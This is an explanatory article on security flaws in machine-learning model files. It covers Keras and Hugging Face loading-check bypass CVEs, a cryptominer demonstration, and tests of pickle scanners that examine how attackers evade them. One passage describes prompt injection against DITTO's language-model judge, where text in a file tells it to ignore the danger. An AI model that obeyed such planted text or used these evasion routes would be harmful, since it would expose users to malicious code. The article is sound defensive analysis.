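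Version 3.15.0 had a similar problem with a layer that wraps a PyTorch model. According to OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444*, rebuilding that layer outside safe mode unpickled its contents without restrictions, even without an explicit request for unsafe loading. People who load a whole model with the standard command and leave safe mode on aren't exposed to either flaw. Both flaws mainly endanger developers whose own tools convert, copy or inspect models piece by piece.

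### What practitioners think safe mode does

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine gave cybersecurity as their main field, and 33 gave machine learning or AI.

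The participants saw four short scripts for loading someone else's model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch. They rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort. One of the PyTorch scripts used the weights-only setting, which restricts what a pickle can load, and the other did not.

| Script | Average comfort | Participants concerned about code execution |
|---|---|---|
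| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and p = 0.005 for PyTorch), and the effect was about twice as large for Keras. Four security specialists and only four of the 44 participants from other fields still worried about code execution with safe mode on.

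Safe mode does make loading safer, so participants were right to feel more comfortable with it on. The survey asked for reasons for discomfort, not whether safe mode makes code execution impossible, so someone who thought the risk was small might not have mentioned it. The 53 participants were self-selected, and the percentages may be quite different in the wider field. Still, four out of 44 is hard to reconcile with a good understanding of the risk, given how many ways around safe mode the same researchers had found.

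With their protections off, both scripts could run arbitrary code, yet participants were more comfortable with the PyTorch one. The name of the setting may explain part of this difference, since "safe mode: off" is an obvious warning, while "weights only: off" means little to someone who doesn't already know about pickle. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that participants may also have seen a risk in the weights-only script because they knew it needed separate code to define the model.

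### TensorFlow's view that a model is a program

TensorFlow's security policy, which the CERT Coordination Center quotes, says that models are practically programs and that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Google's security team likewise told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode for Keras isn't really possible in Python.

This is literally true of TensorFlow's SavedModel format. A SavedModel is a folder that contains the model's weights, a graph (a list of operations and the connections between them), and any other files the model needs. According to Keras' *model saving and loading*, the graph can include traced versions of custom layers, so the model works without the Python classes that defined them. The graph doesn't need to contain any Python code, because TensorFlow has its own implementation of each operation.

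Most operations in a graph do arithmetic, but others read and write files or send messages over a network. These have legitimate uses, such as loading a vocabulary list. Digregorio and colleagues cite TensorAbuse, an attack by Zhu and colleagues that uses ordinary TensorFlow operations to access files and the network while the model makes predictions. An attacker who can write files can often also run code by changing a file that another program will execute.

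Code in a malicious graph may therefore not run until prediction, the third of the moments described above, so a SavedModel that loads without any sign of trouble may still be harmful. Keras had this problem as well, because a .keras file could include a layer that loads an outside SavedModel. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) records that such a layer could run an attacker's code at prediction even with safe mode on. Keras now blocks these layers from loading in safe mode, a change that NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2* lists among that version's security fixes.

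The CERT Coordination Center objected that many users don't know about TensorFlow's policy. People who load a model with a trusted library may assume that only the library's own code will run and that the model will only compute a prediction. The center urged developers to make their software fit those assumptions more closely where they could. Oligo Security said more bluntly that deep learning developers don't read security documentation and that their employers judge them on how well their models work.

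TensorFlow's policy accurately describes what the software does, and it's probably the right assumption for anyone deciding whether to open a stranger's file. But it doesn't justify leaving easy attacks in place. The fix for H5 files, for example, blocked an attack that needed no special technique, even though Google's team was right that the fix wouldn't make safe mode a complete defence.

### Custom code and the trust_remote_code setting

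Hugging Face publishes two popular libraries for downloading and running models: Transformers, which people use mainly for text models, and Diffusers, for models that generate images, video and audio. A user gives the name of a repository, and the library downloads its configuration file, uses it to select the classes the model needs, builds the model from them and loads the weights. Those classes are usually part of the library. But a repository for a new model design may include Python files that define it, and the library has to run those files to build the model.

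A setting called trust_remote_code controls whether the library runs custom code from a model's repository. The setting is off by default, and while it is off, the library stops at any repository that needs custom code and shows an error that names the file and suggests reading it. Storing the weights as safetensors does not affect whether the code runs, because the code is in a separate file.

This is better than a Lambda layer in one respect, because the user can read the source code before agreeing to run it. Many organisations made it a rule to leave the setting off. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told SiliconANGLE (*Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026) that organisations had spent years building policies on the idea that this made loading safe. In 2026, researchers published four CVEs for flaws that let a repository run code even with the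 setting off.

### The flaw in Transformers

The first of these, CVE-2026-4372, involved kernels, small programs that perform a particular operation quickly on a GPU. Transformers can download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages, and importing a package runs code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that trust_remote_code covered custom model code but not kernels.

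Transformers copied almost every field in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including internal ones that only the library was supposed to change, such as the choice of kernel. A malicious configuration file could therefore select a kernel package that the attacker had written. The user would see no warning, and the model could load normally.

Hugging Face fixed this in Transformers 5.3.0 in March 2026, less than two weeks after Pluto Security reported it. The library now ignores the dangerous fields and requires trust_remote_code for kernels from outside an official collection. Pluto Security noted that the list of ignored fields is a denylist, so it protects only against fields the developers thought of. An allowlist of permitted fields would be safer.

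Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, in the roughly six months before the fix. This greatly overstates the number of machines at risk, because the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 1.7 million downloads of that package in the same period, less than 1% as many. The company argues that machines with kernels installed were especially valuable targets because the package is common on GPU servers. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack itself and doesn't report any real victims.

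Users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned a security fix in a single line among other changes, and the CVE came out 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

### The flaws in Diffusers

The three CVEs in Diffusers have a clearer common cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while it was downloading a model, but it decided which code to run in a later step. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, a report for the security company Zafran, explain that an attacker could get past the check by making custom code visible to the second step and not the first. There were several ways to do this:

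- In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code. A file could pass the check as unimportant, and the loader would then run it.
- In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers downloaded the configuration file first and the rest of the repository in a separate request. The repository's owner could change its contents in between.
- In CVE-2026-44513, the check covered the wrong files or didn't happen. Diffusers could take the model from one repository and code from another, but it checked only the first. If the model was already on the user's disk, Diffusers skipped the download step and the check along with it.

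Security researchers call this kind of bug, in which a program checks one thing and later uses another, "time of check to time of use." The name fits CVE-2026-45804 best because the repository itself changes between the two steps. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker couldn't count on catching any particular user. The owner of a popular repository could instead make brief changes from time to time and catch a few of the many people downloading it. Users who already had all the files on their machines were safe.

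The flaws also differ in how much the victim has to do. CVE-2026-44827 worked with the ordinary loading command. One version of CVE-2026-44513 required the user to name a second repository as the source of the code, so an attacker who controlled only a model file would have had to persuade the user to do that.

Hugging Face fixed all three in Diffusers 0.38.0, around the beginning of May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. This is better than fixing each route separately, because any new route to the same loading function must also pass the check. The maintainers advised people who couldn't upgrade to search downloaded models for unexpected Python files before loading them, The Hacker News reported.

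Some of the Keras and Skops flaws follow the same pattern. Skops checked one name and used another, and Keras accepted the safe mode setting in one function but didn't pass it to the function that opened H5 files. The Transformers kernel flaw differs slightly because nothing checked the kernel.

Zaban and Shani found another flaw in Transformers that affects users who have turned on trust_remote_code. In some cases the library looks up the latest version of the repository again when it downloads the code, so a user who has read and approved one version may run a newer one. Transformers prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact version they have reviewed, which also prevents the repository's owner from later changing the code they run.

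## The published demonstration of a miner inside a model file

Code that runs when a model loads can do anything the user can do, including mine cryptocurrency. In February 2025, Szabo and Hadad published a demonstration that described two model files that fetch and start a cryptocurrency miner on the machine that loads them. They argued that such a miner is very hard to notice because it uses the GPU. The demonstration is much better evidence that a model file can deliver a miner than that the miner is hard to notice.

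### The two model files

The first file is a pickled language model. Loading it runs an operating system command, using the same import-and-call mechanism that rebuilds a date in an ordinary pickle. The second is a Keras model with a Lambda layer whose function runs a command when Keras calls the layer, usually during loading. Both commands download and start a mining program called XMRig, so each model file needs to contain only a short command, not the miner.

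Both routes were already known. Szabo and Hadad's contribution was to connect them to mining and to what a GPU's owner can see.

The phrase "GPU Remote Code Execution" in the paper's title is a bit misleading. The attacker's code starts on the CPU, where Python runs, and the attack doesn't need any flaw in the GPU or its driver. The GPU is used only if the miner sends work to it, as any other program might.

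Both routes also depend on how the victim loads the file. Keras's safe mode and PyTorch's newer default loader would block many files like these, so the attack works on the many people who use older software, an unprotected format or an unrestricted loader.

### XMRig mostly suits CPUs

XMRig is a free, open-source miner that supports several mining algorithms on CPUs and GPUs. The algorithm depends on the currency and largely determines whether a CPU or a GPU is worth using.

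The first algorithm XMRig lists is RandomX, which the currency Monero uses. Moneropedia's *RandomX* describes it as optimised for CPUs. To compute each hash, a miner generates a random program and runs it using a large block of data in memory. A GPU's advantage lies in doing many identical operations at once, so giving every hash its own program removes most of that advantage. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a review for the blockchain project Arweave, describes RandomX as resistant to both GPUs and special-purpose mining chips.

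GPUs can still mine Monero, but CPUs are "much more efficient", according to the Monero Project's *Mining Monero*. As a rough comparison, CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* gives about 5,500 hashes a second for an RTX 4090, a top-end gaming GPU, and 22,000 for a Ryzen 9 5950X, a desktop CPU.

Other currencies are better suited to GPUs. XMRig's *Algorithms* lists KawPow, the algorithm behind Ravencoin, as GPU only, and two versions of the Argon2 algorithm as CPU only. XMRig can therefore mine on a GPU, but the NVIDIA hardware that most AI servers use needs extra setup. XMRig's developers keep NVIDIA support in a separate plugin, partly because NVIDIA's programming tools only work with certain compiler versions. The user has to install the plugin and switch it on in the settings. The developers offer ready-made copies for Windows but not for Linux, the system that Szabo and Hadad target,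 so on Linux someone has to compile it. CPU mining is on by default, according to XMRig's *CPU backend*.

If the command in a model file just downloaded the standard Linux version of XMRig and started it on an NVIDIA server, the miner would use only the CPU. An attacker could get around this without much difficulty by compiling the plugin beforehand and downloading it too. Szabo and Hadad describe their miner as running on a GPU, but they don't report the coin, the miner's settings, the test hardware or any GPU readings, so a reader can't confirm that a GPU did any of the mining.

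This matters because their argument about hiding the miner depends on the GPU. They say ordinary security tools look for sustained CPU use, which a miner running on a server's CPU would cause.

*Your Space is My Zone*, a 2026 study of applications that people publish on model hubs, found mining code in 43 of them. It reports XMRig in 22 of these and Monero as the most common currency, with 14. One application, which claimed to enlarge images, was set up to mine on NVIDIA's A100 data-centre GPUs with a different program, lolMiner. These were complete applications with their own code, so they aren't examples of Szabo and Hadad's route, but they also suggest that someone who specifically wants to use the GPU may well choose a miner other than XMRig.

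### Does GPU work hide the miner?

Szabo and Hadad give four reasons a GPU miner would be hard to spot. People expect AI models to load the GPU heavily, most security tools watch the CPU, thousands of parallel operations are hard to inspect, and few organisations monitor their GPUs. They call detection at runtime "exceptionally challenging", but they don't measure a detection rate or report the miner's hash rate, power draw or how much it slows the model down.

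Even if the attacker has solved the plugin problem and the miner runs on the GPU, the attack still has several stages, and most of them leave traces elsewhere.

| Stage | What happens | Where an operator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Python runs the attacker's command | The model file; a record of programs that Python starts |
| Download | The command fetches the miner | Network logs; a new file on disk |
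| Start | The miner begins running | The list of running processes |
| Mining | A processor computes hashes | CPU or GPU utilisation, power, temperature and memory |
| Payment | The miner sends its results to a pool | A recurring outgoing connection |

Moving the miner from the CPU to the GPU changes only the mining stage, so a security tool that doesn't monitor GPUs can still detect that a Python program meant to load a model has downloaded and started an unfamiliar program.

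The miner also can't easily keep running on the GPU without an ordinary process on the host. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) explains that such a process normally controls any code on the GPU. Researchers have shown ways to keep GPU code running without one, but these need administrator rights, which the attacker's code normally has only if the victim loaded the model from an administrator's account.

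A trace is useful only if somebody looks at it. *Your Space is My Zone* found miners with the names of ordinary programs such as Python, and others that used tools to conceal their processes. On a server that runs Python jobs all day, one more process called "python" won't attract much attention. A cloud company may also see less than its customer does, because the customer's processes run inside a virtual machine. So Szabo and Hadad could be right that many miners would go unnoticed in practice, but this would be because nobody was checking, not because the GPU had hidden them.

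The point about parallel work is the weakest of the four, because finding a miner doesn't require following every core's calculations. An operator can check which process is using the GPU, how much memory it has taken and how much power the card is drawing.

Heavy expected use is a better argument, but it involves a trade-off for the attacker. On a GPU fully occupied with training, a miner either earns little or slows the training down, which somebody may investigate. An idle GPU has the most capacity to steal, but the extra load is easiest to see there. The miner would do best on a machine with irregular work and an inattentive owner. Measuring the slowdown would have shown how severe this trade-off is.

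Szabo and Hadad do not survey how many organisations monitor their GPUs, but those that don't could start. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) had already described a prototype detector. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later used built-in readings from NVIDIA GPUs to tell training from other work, including mining.

### A currency that resembles AI work

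The argument about hiding now has a stronger example than it did in February 2025. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in late April 2026, replaces most of the usual hashing with multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), which is also the main operation in neural networks. Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* reported that an RTX 5090 could briefly earn about $33.80 a day, though returns were already falling quickly.

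Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, ran Pearl miners on rented GPUs and recorded the readings from standard monitoring tools. Compute utilisation was 95–100%, which could be mistaken for a busy AI model. But the miners used only 2.7–3.7 GB of GPU memory and less than 30% of the available memory bandwidth, whereas Basu expects a language model working with matrices of the same size to use 16–40 GB and 60–80% of the bandwidth. Basu didn't run such a model for comparison, and a small model might also use little memory, so these readings are a reason to investigate but don't prove mining.

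The difference between miners and models could shrink. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) sets out the theory behind Pearl, a method designed to let a GPU reuse the multiplications from real AI work for mining. A miner that did this would look much more like a model because it would be running one. However, Basu found no sign of AI code in the most popular Pearl miner and estimates that adding it would cut the mining rate by 10–30%. Honest miners have little reason to accept that loss, but a thief might accept it to avoid detection.

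Pearl also makes GPUs more attractive to steal. Basu estimates that an H100, a data-centre GPU that rented for $1.50 an hour, could earn 2.15 coins an hour, worth about $1.63 at 76 cents per coin. That would leave a small profit even for someone paying rent. Actual earnings may be much lower. Basu mined for about eight hours on several rented RTX 3090s and received coins worth about 95 cents, after paying about $5.70 in rent.

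### Scanning as the easier defence

Szabo and Hadad propose several ways to reduce the risk, but they emphasise scanning, which they consider easier than catching a miner at work. This makes sense because a file stays the same while a scanner examines it, and the user can wait for the result before loading it. A monitor has to distinguish the miner from the machine's other activity, and by then the attacker's code has already run and may also have stolen passwords.

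But the difficulty of one defence doesn't show that another works, and Szabo and Hadad don't report an error rate for any scanner. Later tests by Kellas et al. and Qin et al. found that scanners can miss dangerous files.

The model file in the demonstration contains an instruction to fetch the miner, not the miner itself, so a scanner that recognises XMRig will find nothing unless it also recognises that instruction. A pickle that openly names a function for running system commands should be easy to detect. With a Lambda layer, a scanner can easily see that the file contains a stored function, but it has to decode the function to judge whether it is harmful. Flagging every stored function would also flag legitimate ones.

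Restricting outgoing connections would help even if a scanner missed the file. The demonstrated attack downloads the miner over the network, and any miner needs some route to a pool to get paid. Many servers that run models only need to contact a few known addresses, so their owners can block the rest. The attacker's code could still run and damage files on the machine, so these restrictions can't replace a safe loader.

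### What a proof of concept can show

Szabo and Hadad show that a model file can carry an instruction to fetch and start a miner, and that an attacker can do this with either pickle or a Lambda layer. Their working proof of concept is enough to establish that the attack is possible, even though they didn't test a large sample of machines.

One example can't show how often people would find the miner. A fair test would run it alongside several real models on known hardware, and measure how often operators or monitoring tools find it when they aren't given a list of the infected machines. The test would also need clean machines to measure false alarms.

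The thief's earnings depend heavily on how soon the owner discovers the miner. If a miner earns *e* a day and the owner has a constant probability *p* of discovering it each day, it lasts 1/*p* days on average and earns about *e*/*p*. Basu's estimate for an H100 puts *e* at about $39. With a made-up 50% chance of discovery each day, the thief makes about $78 per GPU before losing access. With a 1% chance, the thief makes about $3,900, assuming that the coin's price and the mining difficulty stay the same.

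## Tests of model scanners: what they catch and miss

Szabo and Hadad recommended scanning but did not measure how well it works. Several other teams have tested it. In their tests, scanners catch most undisguised attacks but often miss attacks by people who have studied the scanner. Some scanners also flag so many harmless models that a warning is only weak evidence of an attack.

### How a scanner reads a pickle

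Most model scanners are static, meaning they examine a file without running it. In a pickled model, a static scanner looks for the pickle stream, which may be inside a ZIP archive or another container. It reads the opcodes in order, records every name the file would import without importing any of them, and compares those names with a list. In the pickled date described earlier, it would find one import, the class `date`. If a pickle with the same structure ran a system command instead, the import would be the function that passes commands to the operating system.

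Three free scanners appear in most of the tests. ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI, Fickling from Trail of Bits, and PickleScan from the programmer Matthieu Maitre. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on the models people upload.

| Scanner | Type of list | What it does with a name it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | Lets it through |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Flags it |
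| PickleScan | Both | Reports it as suspicious and leaves the user to judge |

According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), none of these policies works well for models from many different libraries. A denylist has to cover more than Python's few built-in functions that run arbitrary code, because many other functions call them internally. An allowlist has to keep up with every library that people use to build models, so it flags many legitimate functions. Leaving unknown names to the user works only if the user can judge them, but many dangerous functions have ordinary names, and people who see repeated false alarms stop reading the warnings.

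A scanner that checks functions against a list would make mistakes even if the list were perfect, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr` function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but files for the popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues examined 21 recent models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them versions of YOLO, and found nothing malicious in any of them.

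### Watching a model load

A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors what happens. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* introduced one such scanner, ModelTracer, in 2024. It records the Python functions that run and the program's requests to the operating system. It looks for actions such as starting another program, opening a network connection or changing a file's permissions. A researcher then checks anything it flags.

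The study ran ModelTracer on 12,973 models. It flagged 86, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of those gave an attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and the other five took fairly mild actions, such as opening a web browser or listing files. The remaining 72 were false alarms. All 72 models opened a connection from the machine to itself and closed it immediately, and ModelTracer flagged them because it reacted to any connection.

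To look for missed attacks, the researchers checked a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones, but a sample of this size cannot rule out missed attacks. If 0.7% of the models that ModelTracer passed (about 90 files) were malicious, the sample would still contain none about 7% of the time.

Dynamic scanning can catch an attack no matter how the file disguises it, as long as the code does something suspicious during the test. It may miss code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine. The scanner also has to run the malicious file, so its user depends on an isolated environment to contain it. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison for this reason.

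ModelTracer has a denylist of suspicious actions, whereas RE-MOAT, a tool that Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) presented in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, has an allowlist of normal ones. An allowlist works for models because those that use the same library behave much alike, since the library performs most of the operations. It wouldn't work for software in general, because different programs legitimately do very different things. The researchers ran 600 models that they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and listed what those models did. Each list covers one library and one phase, such as loading or prediction, and has only 4 to 21 entries.

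RE-MOAT treats anything else as suspicious, such as a model on the user's disk that contacts a remote server when it loads. The published miner demonstration would trigger this rule because its command downloads the miner. RE-MOAT also monitors models while they make predictions, so it can catch code that doesn't run during loading.

The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 files from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, and observed no missed attacks and no false alarms. The false-alarm result is impressive because the Hugging Face collection is so large. There is less evidence on missed attacks, because it comes mainly from the demonstrations and whichever of the 334 models were malicious.

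### A classifier that counts opcodes

SafePickle is a static scanner that doesn't use a list of names. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, trained a machine-learning classifier to recognise malicious pickles from how often each opcode occurs. For opcode *i*, the classifier receives

*fᵢ* = (number of times opcode *i* occurs) / (total number of opcodes in the file).

Of the pickled date's 15 opcodes, six are MEMOIZE and one is REDUCE, so their frequencies are 40% and about 7%. The classifier's input doesn't identify the function that REDUCE calls. A short pickle that runs a system command can differ from the date in only one opcode, which stores the function's argument as text instead of bytes. SafePickle therefore depends on malicious models having a different overall mix of opcodes from ordinary ones.

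The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. They labeled the files by converting each pickle into ordinary Python code and reading it. They then trained classifiers on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. In the test, the best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

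They summarise this with an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of malicious files caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of malicious files missed. A perfect scanner scores 100%. SafePickle's reported score is 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners in that test.

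SafePickle's score of 90.01% doesn't seem to be comparable with the existing scanners' scores. Its percentages fit a test set in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 score of 82% for detecting malicious files, and averaging that with the F1 score for recognising harmless files gives exactly 90.01%. The existing scanners' scores fit the ordinary F1 formula, without the averaging. SafePickle still scores higher when the same formula is used for all of them, but by less, and 16 malicious files is a very small test.

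SafePickle did worse on files from a different source. Ohayon and colleagues trained the classifier on their own collection, then tested it on the files that Kellas and colleagues had gathered for PickleBall, a restricted loader. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which uses simple lists, caught 97.2% and passed 92.6%. Ohayon and colleagues report F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle and 86.79% for PickleScan, but SafePickle's score may be too high. With the 255 harmless and 82 malicious files listed in the paper, its rates would give an F1 of about 59%.

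SafePickle was better at reading unusual files. It flagged all nine test files that the researchers had built to defeat other scanners, mostly by putting the pickle inside an uncommon archive or compression format. It also caught all five files in a set of real attacks, including the "nullifAI" models that had escaped Hugging Face's scanner. PickleScan and ModelScan caught four of the five, Fickling caught one, and the antivirus program ClamAV caught none. But neither test included any harmless files, and a classifier that flags nearly 40% of unfamiliar harmless models will catch some attacks just because it flags so many files. Ohayon and colleagues leave attacks that deliberately change the mix of opcodes for future work.

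### Following what a file does with each name

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, checks which functions a file names and how it uses them. DITTO lets PyTorch or another library find the pickle stream in the usual way, then intercepts the stream before Python executes it. It simulates the pickle machine and carries out only the routine steps. When an instruction would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's list of approved names, DITTO records it and puts a placeholder on the stack instead of the result.

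DITTO also records any later opcode that uses the placeholder, so it can trace a suspicious import to whatever the file does with it. It then discards the steps unrelated to any suspicious operation, which shortens the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model assesses whether the remaining steps look like a model being rebuilt. In one YOLO model, for example, DITTO's trace showed that `getattr` was only fetching the function that runs part of the network. In a malicious model, the trace showed the file passing a string of the attacker's code to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

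The researchers tested DITTO and the three list-based scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, ranging from 42 bytes to 31.7 gigabytes. They checked the labels themselves and removed one model that an earlier study had mislabeled as malicious. The false-alarm and miss rates below include only the files that each scanner could scan.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
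|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

ModelScan's miss rate of 8.4% leaves out the files it couldn't scan, which makes the scanner look better than it would be in use. It missed seven of the 83 malicious files it could scan, and couldn't scan another nine. A user who loaded every file that ModelScan didn't flag would therefore load 16 of the 92 malicious models, or 17%. Refusing the unscanned files as well would reduce that to seven, but would also block about 26% of the harmless models. PickleScan's 0% miss rate also leaves out unscanned files, including at least seven malicious ones.

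In an earlier part of the study, PickleScan also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. The sample consisted of the 685 unscanned pickled models mentioned earlier and 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe. Including those 21, which were already known to cause false alarms, biased the test against PickleScan, but they were too few to explain a rate this high.

DITTO's results depend heavily on its language model, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the main test. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly obvious demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO raised few false alarms, 20 across three runs. Seven came from the language model, whose output correctly explained that the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious. In the other 13, DITTO's record didn't contain enough information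 to tell whether the file was malicious.

A language model also gives attackers a new target, because they can put text in the file that tells it to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still recognised the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. DITTO is also about 20 times slower than the other scanners, and companies that use an outside language model have to send it information about their private models.

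### Why the tests disagree about false alarms

Ohayon and colleagues report almost the reverse of these false-alarm rates. In their collection, ModelScan and PickleScan flagged every harmless file, while Fickling flagged only 14%. This may be partly because the teams counted alarms differently. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan listed, however minor, while Qin and colleagues followed each tool's documentation.

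A third set of tests, in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), mostly supports Qin and colleagues' findings. ModelScan and PickleScan flagged none of 40 harmless models, while Fickling flagged all of them. In a larger test, Fickling rated 2,834 of 3,000 popular models "likely unsafe". Its default allowlist contains little beyond basic Python types, so it flags almost any real model.

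PickleScan flagged none of the harmless models in one collection, 7% in another, 29% in a third and all of them in a fourth. The false-alarm rate probably depends on how many of the models use functions such as `getattr`, so a company would learn more from running PickleScan on the models it uses than from these figures.

### How malicious files get past scanners

Sometimes the scanner never opens the pickle stream. Machine-learning libraries accept many file formats, partly to support old ones and partly because compression and archives make large models easier to share. A library may unpack several layers before it reaches a pickle. A scanner that doesn't unpack the same layers examines only the outside of the file and finds nothing wrong. In Qin and colleagues' tests, all three list-based scanners failed on the seven files of this kind. DITTO avoids the problem by using the library's own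 loader, if the user picks the right one.

Other files can make a scanner crash or give up partway because they contain something malformed or unsupported. When Python loads such a file, it may run the attacker's code before it reaches that point. Treating a failed scan as a warning largely solves this problem, but it also leads to rejecting harmless files that the scanner can't read.

A file can also call a harmless-looking function that does something dangerous internally. Python and its popular libraries contain thousands of functions, and some run commands or write files as part of their normal work. A denylist of only the obvious names won't catch these. Maintainers can add each one after somebody reports it, but every new library may introduce more such functions.

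Names are hardest to check against a list when their meaning depends on earlier steps. For example, Pickle's EXT opcodes refer to names by number, and Qin and colleagues found that a file can first change the registry where Python looks up those numbers. In their two harmless demonstrations, ModelScan read both files but missed the attacks, while Fickling crashed. PickleScan flagged both files, but only because it didn't recognise the import of the registry functions. DITTO caught both attacks by tracking changes to the registry.

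### Attacks designed to evade scanners

Two studies measured how often a determined attacker can get past scanners. Liu and colleagues, whose analysis tool is called PickleCloak, tested four scanners in 2025: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online service. They found 22 ways that common libraries can load a pickle inside a model file, and all four scanners missed 19 of them. Seven of nine files that caused errors in scanners also got past all four. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's service missed 89% of these, and the other three scanners missed nearly all of them.

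Pradhan and colleagues tested three newer attacks in 2026. The most successful evaded five detection tools 63% of the time on average, with individual tools ranging from catching every file to catching none. That attack works only if the victim receives an altered copy of a trusted Python library along with the model. Pradhan and colleagues call their collection of 3,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless models PickleBench. Qin and colleagues use the same name for a different set of 1,051 models, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

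Researchers chose the attacks in these tests because they expected scanners to have trouble with them, so the rates don't measure the share of real attacks that get through. But they show that a competent attacker who can test files against the public scanners has a good chance of finding one that passes.

Protect AI confirmed some of Liu and colleagues' reports, updated its online scanner and paid $6,000 in rewards. More than 40 reports were still waiting for review when the paper came out. Keras's developers closed one of the routes in version 3.9.0. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, said the route reported to them was an intentional feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit and put off fixing another for a year, saying it couldn't fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable".

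Pradhan and colleagues said they would disclose their attacks to Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, and don't report any replies. They also suggest that scanners check for tampering with the Python installation. Adding this check to Fickling improved its F1 score by 5%.

### When malicious files are rare

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious models are much rarer than harmless ones. If a share *p* of files is malicious, and a scanner flags a share *a* of harmless files and misses a share *m* of malicious ones, then

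false alarms per real find = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *m*)].

If one file in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner catches every malicious file, DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 70 false alarms for each malicious file found. A rate of 25%, like PickleScan's on the 706 models, would mean about 2,500.

This problem is hard to see in the test collections because malicious files make up almost 9% of Qin and colleagues' models. On that mix, DITTO raised an average of seven false alarms for 92 malicious files correctly flagged. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, the same error rates would reduce its F1 score from 0.966 to about 0.03, and somebody would have to check 71 warnings to find one malicious file.

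False alarms are a bigger problem for a model hub than for someone choosing a single model. A hub that scanned a million files would get about 7,000 false alarms while finding 100 malicious models, and few hubs could afford to have an expert check every one. For the person choosing one model, a warning from DITTO would raise the chance that the file is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 71, which is a good reason to look for another copy or a safer format.

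RE-MOAT's result of no false alarms in 77,974 files suggests that a scanner could work at a hub's scale. If those files are typical, the result is good evidence that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.004%. In the example above, a rate that low would mean fewer than one false alarm for every two malicious files.

### What a scanner can tell about a Lambda layer

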